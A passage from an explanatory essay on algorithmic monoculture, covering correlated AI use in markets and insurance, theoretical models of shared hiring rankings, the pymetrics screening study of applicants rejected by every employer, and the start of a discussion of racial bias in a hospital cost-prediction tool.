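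The estimate assumes that about 70% of institutions use AI and that the similarity between their signals is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because δ is proportional to that similarity, AI would have no effect in the model if the similarity were zero. The model therefore describes the consequences of similar signals but cannot show that AI has made signals similar. Faster decay isn't necessarily bad for society, since it can mean that prices reflect information sooner. The danger comes from the crowded positions. Meng and Chen prove within their model that prices are most accurate at a higher level of AI adoption than the level at which the market is least fragile.

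Meng and Chen report in their abstract that the similarity of simulated portfolios rose by 42% between 2013 and 2024. They calibrated the simulation to the filings in which large American investment managers report their holdings, but the 42% is not a measurement of real portfolios. The Bloomberg story describes their work as a study of nearly one million fund holdings that found portfolios growing more similar as AI spread, which would be stronger evidence. Even a measured rise would not show on its own that AI was the cause, because most of the period came before ChatGPT, and other trends, such as the growth of index funds, also make portfolios more alike.

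The Straits Times cautions that none of the studies proves that AI will make markets more fragile, and that crowded trades, especially in technology stocks, were common in American markets long before AI.

### Many insurance claims from one cause

Insurers care about correlation because their business depends on independent losses. Suppose an insurer covers all 100 offices against the cost of faulty letters, and each office has a 10% chance of making a claim each year. If the insurer keeps enough money for 20 claims, it is in the same position as the larger advice centre. With unrelated systems, it would run out less than once in 1,000 years. With a shared model, it would face 100 claims in one year out of ten. Covering more offices would normally make its losses more predictable, but not if they all use the same model.

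*The AI resilience challenge*, a report by Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen, applies this reasoning to AI in general. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), the report distinguishes concentration, in which many firms depend on one supplier, from correlation, in which apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, designs or ways of making decisions. Correlation is harder to detect because there may be no single breakdown to reveal it. An insurer might notice it only after several unrelated customers have made similar claims or faced similar complaints and lawsuits.

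The report is based on 50 interviews, not claims data. According to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*, Zurich commissioned it, and 36 of the interviewees were Zurich's own executives. They probably understand the business well, but the report is evidence of what one insurer fears.

So far, insurers' losses from AI have been small. AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims, according to an Allianz Commercial report cited in IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026). Yet in Allianz's annual survey of business risks, AI rose from tenth place to second in 2026. Allianz argues that claims understate the true exposure because insurers may record a loss involving AI under an older heading such as cyber or product liability. This is plausible, but if losses are recorded that way, Allianz's argument is hard to check.

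Mreža's *Umjetna inteligencija je preskupa za osiguranje* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. According to the article, insurers worry more about thousands of simultaneous claims than about any single large payout. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* summarises a study by Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen, who considers errors with clear causes and limited losses insurable but thinks failures across many organisations at once are much harder to cover.

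The withdrawal of insurance could be another threshold beyond which losses grow sharply. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimates that an AI catastrophe might do about $100 billion of direct damage, but that the wider cost could reach trillions if insurers stopped offering cover, businesses slowed their use of AI and investors pulled out. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance. AIUC is an interested party, so its estimate is best read as a scenario.

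Much of the insurance evidence also concerns outages and wrong answers, which cause losses that people can claim for. An applicant who never learns that she could have appealed is unlikely to sue, so her loss would not appear in any insurer's figures. That could change if a court ruled that letters without the line about appeals were unfair and ordered the offices to reopen old cases. About ten of the 100 offices would have to do so if their systems were unrelated, but if they shared a model, either all of them would or none would.

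## What happens when competing firms adopt the same model

The 100 offices would share a model only if each chose it. Researchers have mostly studied such choices in hiring, where firms compete for the same people. They have found that every firm can have a good reason to adopt a shared model that leaves them all worse off. They have also found that competition limits the damage, because a firm can profit from whatever the shared model misses. It is doubtful whether that protection extends to an attribute that earns nobody a profit.

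### Two firms and one ranking

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or buy a ranking from a vendor. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The firms' own evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms buy it, they share its mistakes.

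The theorem has two conditions. Let π, σ and τ be independent rankings, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the people ranked first and second in π. E[ ] means the average, and the vertical bar means "given that".

1. E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0 when π and σ are equally accurate. If two rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on each is still better, on average, than the second. This is equivalent to saying that the firm that hires second would rather have an independent ranking than a copy of its rival's, if both are equally accurate.
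2. E[π₁ without σ's first choice] < E[π₁ without τ's first choice] when σ is more accurate than τ, and τ is as accurate as π. The firm that hires second does better if its rival has worse information, because the rival is then less likely to have taken the best person.

If the two conditions hold, then however accurate the evaluators are, there is some higher level of accuracy for the vendor's algorithm at which each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Yet at that level, the total value of the two people hired is lower when both firms use the algorithm than when both use evaluators.

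To prove this, Kleinberg and Raghavan find the accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. By the second condition, a firm using its own evaluator does worse when its rival uses the algorithm than when its rival also uses an evaluator. At this accuracy, both firms therefore do worse sharing the algorithm than if each used its own evaluator. Making the algorithm slightly more accurate gives each firm a reason to adopt it but reduces the loss by only a little.

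### An example with three candidates

In this example, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the probability of each order is proportional to φ^(−d), where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and a higher φ means greater accuracy. A firm's own ranking, with φ = 2, puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the shared ranking, with φ = 2.15, does so 59.5% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

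| Firm's ranking | Rival's ranking | If the firm hires first | If it hires second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 71.4 | 52.7 | 62.1 |
| Shared | Own | 73.3 | 53.9 | 63.6 |
| Own | Shared | 71.4 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Shared | Shared | 73.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 |

If the rival uses its own ranking, switching to the shared one raises the firm's average from 62.1 to 63.6. If the rival uses the shared ranking, switching raises it from 61.5 to 61.7. Both firms therefore switch and average 61.7, less than the 62.1 they would have averaged if neither had switched.

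The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the same ranking, it has to take the second candidate on the list, who is worth 50 on average, the same as a candidate picked at random. It would do better with a less accurate ranking of its own, because it would sometimes find the best candidate after the first firm had overlooked her. She ends up with neither job 12.9% of the time when the firms share the more accurate ranking and 11.6% of the time when they use separate ones.

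The loss in this example is only 0.7%, and it occurs only when the shared ranking puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival used the shared ranking would keep its own ranking. Above it, both firms would gain by sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in another case with three candidates. In a case with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell only from about 0.552 to 0.551.

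The effect also depends on how ranking errors are modeled. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates when the errors in the candidates' scores are normally distributed, but some other distributions violate them. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, independence has no value, and a firm does best with the best ranking it can get.

### Many employers

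With more firms, independent evaluation can be much more valuable. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, model a large market in which each applicant has a true value and firms see only noisy estimates of it. All firms see the same estimate under monoculture, while each firm has its own under polyculture. Every firm makes an offer to each applicant whose estimate is above a cutoff, and applicants, who differ in which firms they like best, accept the offer they prefer. The cutoff adjusts until all jobs are filled.

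Under polyculture, an applicant gets a job if her highest estimate is above the cutoff, so her outcome depends on her true value plus the largest of many independent errors. If the errors have light tails, as in a normal distribution, and there are many firms, this largest error is nearly the same for every applicant and barely changes their ranking. The firms therefore hire almost exactly the best applicants, even if each firm's estimates are poor and the firms share no information.

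This result depends heavily on the kind of error evaluators make. In a sequel, *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg consider long-tailed errors, a few of which are far larger than any real difference between applicants. With enough firms, every applicant then has almost the same chance of a job, whatever her ability. Polyculture can therefore lead to nearly perfect or nearly random selection, so predicting its benefit requires knowing what kind of errors evaluators make.

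Monoculture has advantages for applicants. Anyone who passes the shared cutoff passes it everywhere, so every successful applicant gets her favourite employer. Under polyculture, she may have only one offer, from a firm she likes less. Monoculture gives some good applicants a better chance of their favourite job but a worse chance of any job. Polyculture also gives a larger advantage to people who can send many applications.

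### A limit on the loss

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) examines how large the loss from shared rankings can be. (Robert Kleinberg co-wrote this paper, while Jon Kleinberg worked on the two-firm theorem.) An equilibrium is an outcome in which no firm could gain by changing its own choice, and the price of anarchy is the best total value the firms could achieve divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. The paper proves that this ratio is at most 2 for any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings, so even in the worst equilibrium the firms get at least half of the best achievable total.

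The proof compares the best outcome with an equilibrium. For each firm, Kleinberg and his co-authors ask whether the person it would hire in the best outcome is still available when its turn comes in the equilibrium.

- If people who account for at least half of the best total have already gone to earlier firms, the equilibrium includes them and is worth at least half of the best total.
- Otherwise, people worth more than half of that total are still available to the firms that would have hired them. Each firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best outcome and do at least as well, on average, as hiring that person. Since no firm gains by switching, the firms must already be getting at least half of the best total between them.

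They also describe a case that comes arbitrarily close to 2. Many firms choose from a huge pool in which only two people have any value, and they are almost equally good. One shared ranking always puts the better of the two first and orders everybody else at random. Another puts both near the top, in no particular order. Each firm prefers the first ranking because it gets the better person if it picks first, so together the firms hire only one of the two. If they had all used the second ranking, they would have hired both. Every firm uses the same ranking in the better outcome too, so the loss comes from selfish choice and not from sharing a ranking.

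The limit of 2 requires every ranking to be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong order, whatever it does with the others. If biased rankings break this rule without restriction, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. For milder bias, the limit is:

1 + 1 / (1 − δ)²

Here the right order is at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one. When δ is 0.2, the limit rises to about 2.6. The result also doesn't cover people who are worth less to a firm than their wages. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that if the pool includes such people, the total can be negative under monoculture even though a positive total was possible.

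### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also worked on the two-firm theorem, so he is partly qualifying his own result. They dispute that monoculture shuts more people out of work, but take more seriously the worry that it discourages trying unfamiliar candidates. They reply to the argument from accuracy in three parts.

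First, real evaluators make correlated errors. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and algorithms learn from overlapping data. The stronger the correlation, the less polyculture gains from having many opinions. This weakens Peng and Garg's result in particular, because it relies on a large number of independent errors.

Second, firms don't have to use the shared model. If it screens out good candidates, a firm that uses another method can hire them, so a monoculture can last only if it is accurate enough to leave newcomers little to gain. Hedden and Raghavan cite the limit of 2 in support. Drug companies have a similar reason to differ, since only one of them can patent a given compound and they would gain little by all pursuing the one that a shared algorithm ranks highest.

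Third, a single model can combine many. To test this, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's value had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three systems:

- Ordinary monoculture, in which all the firms used one estimate of each candidate.
- Polyculture, in which each firm used an independent estimate of its own.
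- Ensemble monoculture, in which all the firms used the average of the estimates from the polyculture.

They compared the systems first with firms hiring one after another, and then in a matching market where each firm had ten jobs. They scored each system from 0 (the firms hired the worst possible group) to 1 (they hired the best), and averaged 1,000 runs for each number of firms. The ensemble scored highest every time, with polyculture slightly lower and ordinary monoculture somewhat lower still.

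The ensemble performs best because every decision uses all the information. With 25 firms, averaging 25 independent errors reduces their standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1, whereas a firm in the polyculture relies on one estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The size of this advantage depends on the errors being independent, which Hedden and Raghavan consider unrealistic, because averaging does not remove an error that all the estimates share. They also concede that an ensemble may be impractical. Somebody would have to keep producing all the separate estimates, and if these came from hiring managers, there would be little point in building an algorithm.

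Still, the simulation makes it hard to object to monoculture itself. Ordinary monoculture lacked information, but a shared model can have as much information as people put into it.

### A freight market that spreads demand out

In Ezaki and colleagues' simulation of AI agents that book lorries, the agents' choices were highly uniform on the first day, as in the earlier comparison of suppliers, but the market corrected much of this uniformity over time. Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room that day. Carriers that had to turn loads away raised their prices, and those with spare room cut theirs.

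When GPT agents chose among 20 carriers, the three most popular carriers averaged 79% of first choices on the first day. By the end of the month, their share had settled at about 42% in a running total weighted towards recent days. Random choice would have given 18%. In one run, the favourite carrier's price reached the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Carriers with no reviews, which might never have found a customer in a calmer market, received the overflow and built up a record.

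When the researchers made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite lost its lead more gradually but ended up with a similar share. They conclude that demand dispersed because lorries filled up, while prices determined how quickly. The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the shippers' gains.

The results also varied by model. With 20 carriers on the list, the top three's final share was 43% for GPT agents and 51% for Gemini agents, but for Claude agents it stayed between 25% and 31% however long the list was. The initial uniformity is probably close to a worst case, because all 50 agents in a run used the same prompt template, whereas real shippers would write different instructions and have different contracts.

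In this design, a carrier's reliability affected only its reviews, so an agent that chose an unreliable carrier lost neither money nor cargo. In one run that Ezaki and colleagues examined closely, agents told to put reliability first chose carriers with an average reliability of 0.88, while those told to put cost first chose carriers that averaged 0.45. The market corrected overcrowding for all agents through rejected loads and higher prices, but it did not correct low reliability, which only some agents were told to value.

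### When no firm gains by noticing the gap

Firms that are hiring have an incentive to avoid monoculture. In the example with three candidates, a firm that hires second from a shared list could raise its average from 50.0 to 51.6 by using its own ranking. The shared ranking therefore has to be clearly more accurate before both firms adopt it. The 100 offices have no such incentive, because an office gains nothing by sending letters that differ from those of other offices. A shared drafting model that is only slightly cheaper could replace 100 separate systems and eliminate the accidental variety among their letters.

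There is also no limit on how many housing offices can leave the same sentence out of their letters. Two employers cannot hire the same person full-time, and a full lorry cannot take another load, so when firms agree on a favourite, some still have to choose another. Hedden and Raghavan discuss film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. They expect the juries to differ because viewers would stop watching ceremonies with identical results. Housing offices don't face that pressure, because refused applicants cannot take their application to an office with better letters.

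The limit on the price of anarchy does not apply either, because it covers only the value that the firms receive. Suppose a letter is worth 10 to an office, and adding the line about appeals lowers that to 9 but is worth 21 to the applicant. Every office leaves the line out, so each letter has a total value of 10 instead of 30. The ratio here is 3, but it has no upper limit, because the line could be worth any amount to the applicant without changing what the office does.

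Separate systems would fail in the same way in this example, since each office would still save the 1. Sharing a model matters more when the line costs nothing, but even then no office has a reason to restore it. Hedden and Raghavan's point about newcomers applies in reverse, because a monoculture can be accurate enough to keep out every competitor and still lack many attributes that customers don't pay for.

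Ensembles would not automatically solve this problem. If 30 of 100 separate drafting systems included the appeal line, an ensemble that followed the majority would leave it out of every letter. One that picked the draft with the best scores for speed and wording would include it only by luck. To keep the line, the designer would have to design the ensemble to retain anything useful from any draft, and somebody would have to decide what counts as useful.

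None of these researchers modelled an attribute that benefits no firm, so we have to rely largely on reasoning to identify what could replace the profit motive. In private markets, customers might provide an incentive. An insurer whose refusal letters clearly explained how to challenge the decision could in principle attract business. But people see such a letter only after they have bought the policy, and most never see one, so the reward would be weak.

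Outsiders may have a better reason to notice that the letters omit the line about appeals. A law firm that charges only when it wins can profit by finding applicants who didn't know they could appeal, and if enough of them succeed, the omission will start to cost the offices money. This works only when a successful appeal is worth more than the lawyer's time. A family that has lost its home might find a lawyer, but a man refused a parking permit probably would not. It also works only for attributes that a court can enforce, which excludes patience with a confused applicant.

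## Job screening by one vendor for many employers

In theory, employers who share a screening tool may pass over the same people, but theory alone can't establish how often this happens. Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 hiring study looked for this pattern in records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software recommends job applicants to employers. The records cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. According to the researchers, no earlier dataset recorded how real hiring algorithms treated the same applicant at several employers. pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

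### Games instead of résumés

An applicant to one of these employers plays 12 or 16 short online games, which are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and appetite for risk. At least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role play the games too, and the vendor trains models for that employer to distinguish their gameplay from that of random people in its database. One model can serve several positions. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 means "recommend" and a lower one means "do not recommend".

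On average, 41.8% of applications ended without a recommendation. The researchers counted these as rejections because a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications, too many for a hiring manager to read. The assumption is reasonable, but the researchers could not see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

Of the 555 models in the data, only 42 served more than one employer, and very few people were assessed by the same model at two companies. The employers shared the vendor's method, its database of random players, and 12 games that every position used. The vendor also stores each person's results and reuses them for 330 days, so if someone applies to five employers in one spring, the vendor sends much the same results to five models.

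This is monoculture in the wider sense, with unusually thorough adaptation. Most of these employers had a model trained on their own staff, whereas each office in the refusal-letter example might write its own prompt. If adaptation reliably removed shared gaps, those gaps should have been hard to find here.

### Racial disparities that an average hides

The researchers first looked for racial disparities, using the test that American regulators apply to hiring. The test divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. If 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 breaks the "four-fifths rule", and if the difference is also statistically significant, the job has an adverse impact on that group. Such a finding can prompt an investigation, but does not prove that the employer broke the law.

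When the researchers pooled all the applications, the vendor's software passed the test. It recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest ratio was 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in an earlier study. But the guidelines apply to each job separately, and an average over many jobs can hide opposite errors in different jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The table shows the results for each position.

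| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Members of the group who applied to at least one such position | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| The group's applications that went to such positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations if these positions had treated the group like the most-recommended one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These figures correct for the false alarms that testing hundreds of positions will produce. Without that correction, the shares of positions rise to 17.6% and 8.5%. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers left out any position with fewer than 30 applicants who had done so. They therefore expect the true number of affected applications to be higher.

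This is better evidence of bias than of harm from monoculture. Nearly nine in ten of the positions tested had no adverse impact on Black applicants, so the software did not have the same fault everywhere. The researchers wrote in an article for Stanford HAI that the tools "increase racial bias", but their study did not examine how these employers chose people before they bought the software. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith that the paper contains no causal evidence. She guesses that some ways of playing the games act as proxies for race, and that the staff on whom the vendor trained the models were not very diverse. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

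Employers have a legal reason to want racial fairness, and the vendor aimed to remove bias from every model it built. But it published its results as an average over all its customers, and that average looked fine. If racial disparities can persist even though the law protects fairness and the vendor tests for it, attributes that nobody tests for are probably at greater risk of neglect.

### No recommendation from any employer

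The study's main evidence on monoculture is the share of people who were turned down everywhere they applied. Ten percent of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some people would be this unlucky even if the decisions for different positions were independent. As with the homogenization ratio, the benchmark is the rate that independent decisions would produce, given each position's actual rejection rate. The observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications, by much more than chance could explain.

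If every position independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, roughly 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, as would roughly 0.02% of people who applied to ten. (With a rejection rate of 50%, the figures would be about 6% and 0.1%.) The observed rates of 10% and 4% are higher, and the relative gap is much wider for ten applications than for four.

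However, the figure for ten applications is based on few people. About 84% of applicants sent only one application, and 522 sent exactly ten, so the 4% represents about 20 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it represents roughly 3,600 people.

The observed rate could exceed the benchmark without any shared software in at least two ways. One is that some people are better candidates than others. Suppose that half of all applicants have a 20% chance of rejection at each position and the other half have a 63.6% chance. The average is still 41.8%, but about 8% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all of them, even if every employer decided independently. The study has no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so its data can't show how much of the excess comes from real differences between them. But only about 0.5% of people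 who applied to ten positions would be rejected from all ten in this example, so the differences would have to be larger to explain the observed 4%.

The other is that people who find a job usually stop applying. Those who send a fourth application are disproportionately people whom earlier employers turned down, which could push the rate above the benchmark even if employers decided independently.

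### Replaying applicants through other jobs

An algorithm can assess a person for a job she never applied for, which would be impractical to arrange with hundreds of human managers. The researchers used this to test whether people failed everywhere only because they had chosen unsuitable jobs. They asked pymetrics to run the stored results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. This worked for 939 of the applicants.

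Even the least successful person received recommendations from 52 of the 495 models, or about 11%, so the models were far from identical. But that person would need to apply very widely to benefit. If she picked ten models at random, she would have about a one-in-three chance of no recommendation, and with 25 the chance would still be about 6%.

Real applicants do not choose from every job in the market, so the researchers limited each person to the models she had faced and any models that shared at least one applicant with them. This gave people an average of 145 models, compared with the 1.23 they had faced. The researchers then drew some of these models at random for each person and measured the share of people who failed all of them. That share fell below 0.1% with 25 models, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

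Because the researchers decided how many models each person faced, the replay avoids the problem of people who stop applying, but it does not control for differences in ability. A person who would do most of these jobs badly would fail many of the models even if 495 unrelated vendors had built them.

### Applications to 108 large firms

The study's closest approximation to a polyculture comes from an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters. They sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between October 2019 and April 2021 and recorded which ones led to a callback. Some of the companies probably used screening software, but they are unlikely to have all relied on the same vendor.

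Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with their benchmark and found them consistent with employers deciding independently. Of the fictitious people who sent four applications, 28.9% received no callback, compared with 33.3% expected if employers decided independently. Of those who sent ten, 3.2% received none, compared with 6.4% expected. Over the whole dataset, the differences from the benchmark were no larger than chance would produce. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess of people rejected everywhere in the pymetrics data may be specific to screening by a single provider.

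The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be equally appealing to each employer. Real applicants differ, but if no applicant is much better than another, there is little reason for the same one to fail everywhere, whoever does the screening. The fictitious applicants also never stopped applying because they had found a job. The experiment therefore largely excludes both alternative explanations for the pymetrics results, and either could account for some of the contrast between the datasets.

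The experiment also covered only entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics data covered jobs up to director level around the world. Callbacks are harder to get than recommendations, so more of the fictitious applicants failed at every one of four positions, even though the companies seem to have decided independently. A better comparison would use real applicants whom several vendors had screened for similar jobs, but the researchers know of no way to get such data from other vendors.

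### Language models as recruiters

Employers could also screen applicants with general-purpose language models. In their study of shared mistakes, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate real résumés, then used the ratings to simulate a job market. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. When 20 firms used randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants received no interview. If each firm had picked its quarter of applicants independently of the others, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

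Applicants still fared much better when firms used different models than when they all used the same one. With a single model, every firm would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants and excluded the other 75%. Drawing every model from one company, or using the latest model from each of five companies, excluded slightly more people than drawing models at random.

However, all the firms in each simulated market had the same job description. Twenty perfect recruiters would also have agreed on the best quarter of applicants and excluded everybody else, so the exclusion rate alone cannot distinguish shared mistakes from shared good judgement. Kim and colleagues accept that some exclusion may be reasonable if certain résumés are a poor fit. In a real market, firms have different jobs to fill, so an applicant who suits none of the first 20 might suit the next.

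Kim and colleagues ran another simulation, of hiring rather than interviews, in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, one at each firm. Half of the applicants would end up without a job whichever models the firms used. As Peng and Garg's theory predicts, when all the firms used one model, applicants who found work got firms they liked better, on average, and applying widely gave less of an advantage. A person who sent 30 applications was then about twice as likely to find work as a person who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The one-model market was therefore better for applicants in some ways, even though it had the most exclusion at the interview stage.

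### Is exclusion from every employer a separate wrong?

Kathleen Creel, who worked on the hiring study, has argued with several co-authors that being screened out by every employer is a particular kind of harm. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects has another chance if the next employer uses a different method, but employers that all use the same method will repeat the mistake. In their view, the harm doesn't depend on race or any other protected characteristic, so a shared model that marked down a random collection of unrelated people would still wrong them. Creel told the Financial Times, in remarks that Lichtenberg quotes, that when one vendor dominates, its "quirks or shortfalls can be present across that entire sector".

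According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel defends this view in an unpublished manuscript using contractualism, the moral theory that an arrangement is wrong if somebody affected by it could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject monoculture if a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than move it to other people. She would prefer each firm to add some randomness to its screening, so that a person just below the cutoff at one firm might get through at another. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that relieving severe bottlenecks in algorithmic decisions is an urgent priority, so that opportunities are open to many different people.

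Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture doesn't change the number of people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one person from a pool of 100, ten people are left without a job whether the firms use one ranking or 90. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all, because the runner-up at the first firm is at the top of the same list when the second firm hires. Monoculture would leave more people jobless if every firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed line, but in that case there would be more jobs under polyculture, and they see no evidence for this.

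They also argue that an applicant whom a model screens out did have a chance before she applied, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the title when the season began.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture does not necessarily keep the same people out of work. If it did, it might be worse even with the same number of people unemployed. They use examples like this one. Ann, Beth and Clara want two jobs. The first firm to hire ranks them in that order and the second ranks them in reverse, so Ann and Clara are hired, and Beth is left out although neither firm ranked her last. A year later, both firms reverse their rankings. The first now hires Clara and the second hires Ann, so Beth is left out again. If the firms had shared one ranking, reversing it would have changed who was left out.

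They treat the exclusion of whole groups similarly. If every available algorithm ranked all members of some group at the bottom, a monoculture would certainly exclude that group, while a polyculture might not. If no algorithm were that biased, a monoculture could not exclude the whole group, but a polyculture still could by accident. They conclude that it is far from clear which system is riskier.

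### What the argument leaves open

Hedden and Raghavan are probably right about the number of people out of work, except that, as they mention, some jobs may stay empty if firms all pursue the same few candidates. The hiring study can't provide evidence against them, because it counts recommendations, not jobs.

It also matters how unemployment is spread across people. Twelve months of unemployment could fall on 12 people for a month each or on one person for a year, and the year is probably worse. Bommasani and colleagues cite research that links long unemployment to lost savings, worse health and fewer interviews. Such harm grows faster than the time out of work, so it matters whether the same people are rejected again and again.

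Hedden and Raghavan doubt that they would, because any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. The pymetrics system only partly does so. It scores people on their games, not their qualifications, and reuses the results for 330 days, so a person who retrains after a rejection may be judged on the same results for most of a year. After that she can play again, but the study does not report whether people who failed everywhere did better the next time.

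Creel's argument also has a gap. If the number of jobs is fixed, randomness in screening gives some people jobs only by taking them from others, though it can increase the number of people whose applications somebody reads. Her case is therefore strongest if being considered is worth something even to people who don't get the job. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview provides practice and perhaps confidence, but they doubt that a person gains much if a manager reads her application and she never hears about it. Counting recommendations, as the hiring study does, cannot settle whether consideration alone benefits applicants.

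The argument from a fixed number of jobs does not apply to the refusal letters. When one applicant loses a job, another gets it, but nobody gets a better letter because an office left out the appeal line. All 100 offices could include the line at once. A critic of monoculture could therefore be right about the letters even if wrong about jobs.

### No employer is paid to look at the whole

An employer buys screening software to get a good shortlist. The quality of that shortlist doesn't depend on whether every other employer also rejects the people it turns away, so it has no reason to ask the vendor about this or to pay for a model that makes it less likely. Consideration by at least one employer is therefore an unrewarded attribute. Like variety among traders, it is a property of all the employers' decisions together, and no employer could provide it alone.

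It is also hard to see how one applicant fares across many employers. Each employer knows only its own decisions. The federal government collects figures on the race and sex of large companies' staff, but these are totals, so officials cannot follow one applicant from company to company. The vendor could, because it gives every applicant a unique number. The researchers relied on those numbers for their study, but nothing suggests that any customer had asked for a count of applicants' results across employers.

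Racial disparities are different, because the law gives employers a reason to ask about them. Even so, Bana told Smith her impression is that firms often aren't fully aware of how their filters change the applicant pool. She advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the software and see how they fare. An employer might do this out of self-interest, since it could find good applicants the model had been rejecting. But the employer would not learn from the test whether anyone else had considered the applicants it still rejected.

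The study is strong evidence that the same people can fail screening at many employers even when a vendor has built separate models for most of those employers. It is weaker evidence that sharing a vendor caused this, because the employers may all have wanted similar people, and separate vendors might have screened for them in similar ways. Equivalent evidence about the refusal letters would come from a supplier that trained a separate drafting model for each office and a researcher who counted what all the letters left out.

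## Attributes that changed for many people at once

Such a count would be hard to arrange, so the nearest evidence comes from other AI systems that served many people. Four qualities of these systems are possible examples of correlated neglect: the weight a hospital tool gives to medical need, a chatbot's candour, the range of claims in chatbots' answers, and the security of code that AI writes. A quality is an example only if it weakened while nobody rewarded it, and if sharing a model made the loss more widespread than common incentives alone would have.

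### Medical cost in place of medical need

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products. Its maker had trained it to predict each patient's care costs for the following year, on the assumption that the most expensive patients would also need the most help.

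The researchers used records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They compared the patients' risk scores with their later illnesses and costs. At the cutoff score for qualifying automatically for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

The software was nevertheless good at predicting cost. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to poorer access to care and worse treatment by the health system, so a tool that predicted cost correctly would underrate their needs. The usual check did not reveal this problem, just as the pooled averages did not reveal the one with the hiring software.

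The study is best known for estimating that, without the bias, Black patients' share of the automatic places would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. No real tool could match this result, because the calculation uses the illnesses that the tool would have to predict. A more realistic guide to what a tool could achieve is an experiment in which Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted.

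| What the software predicts | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
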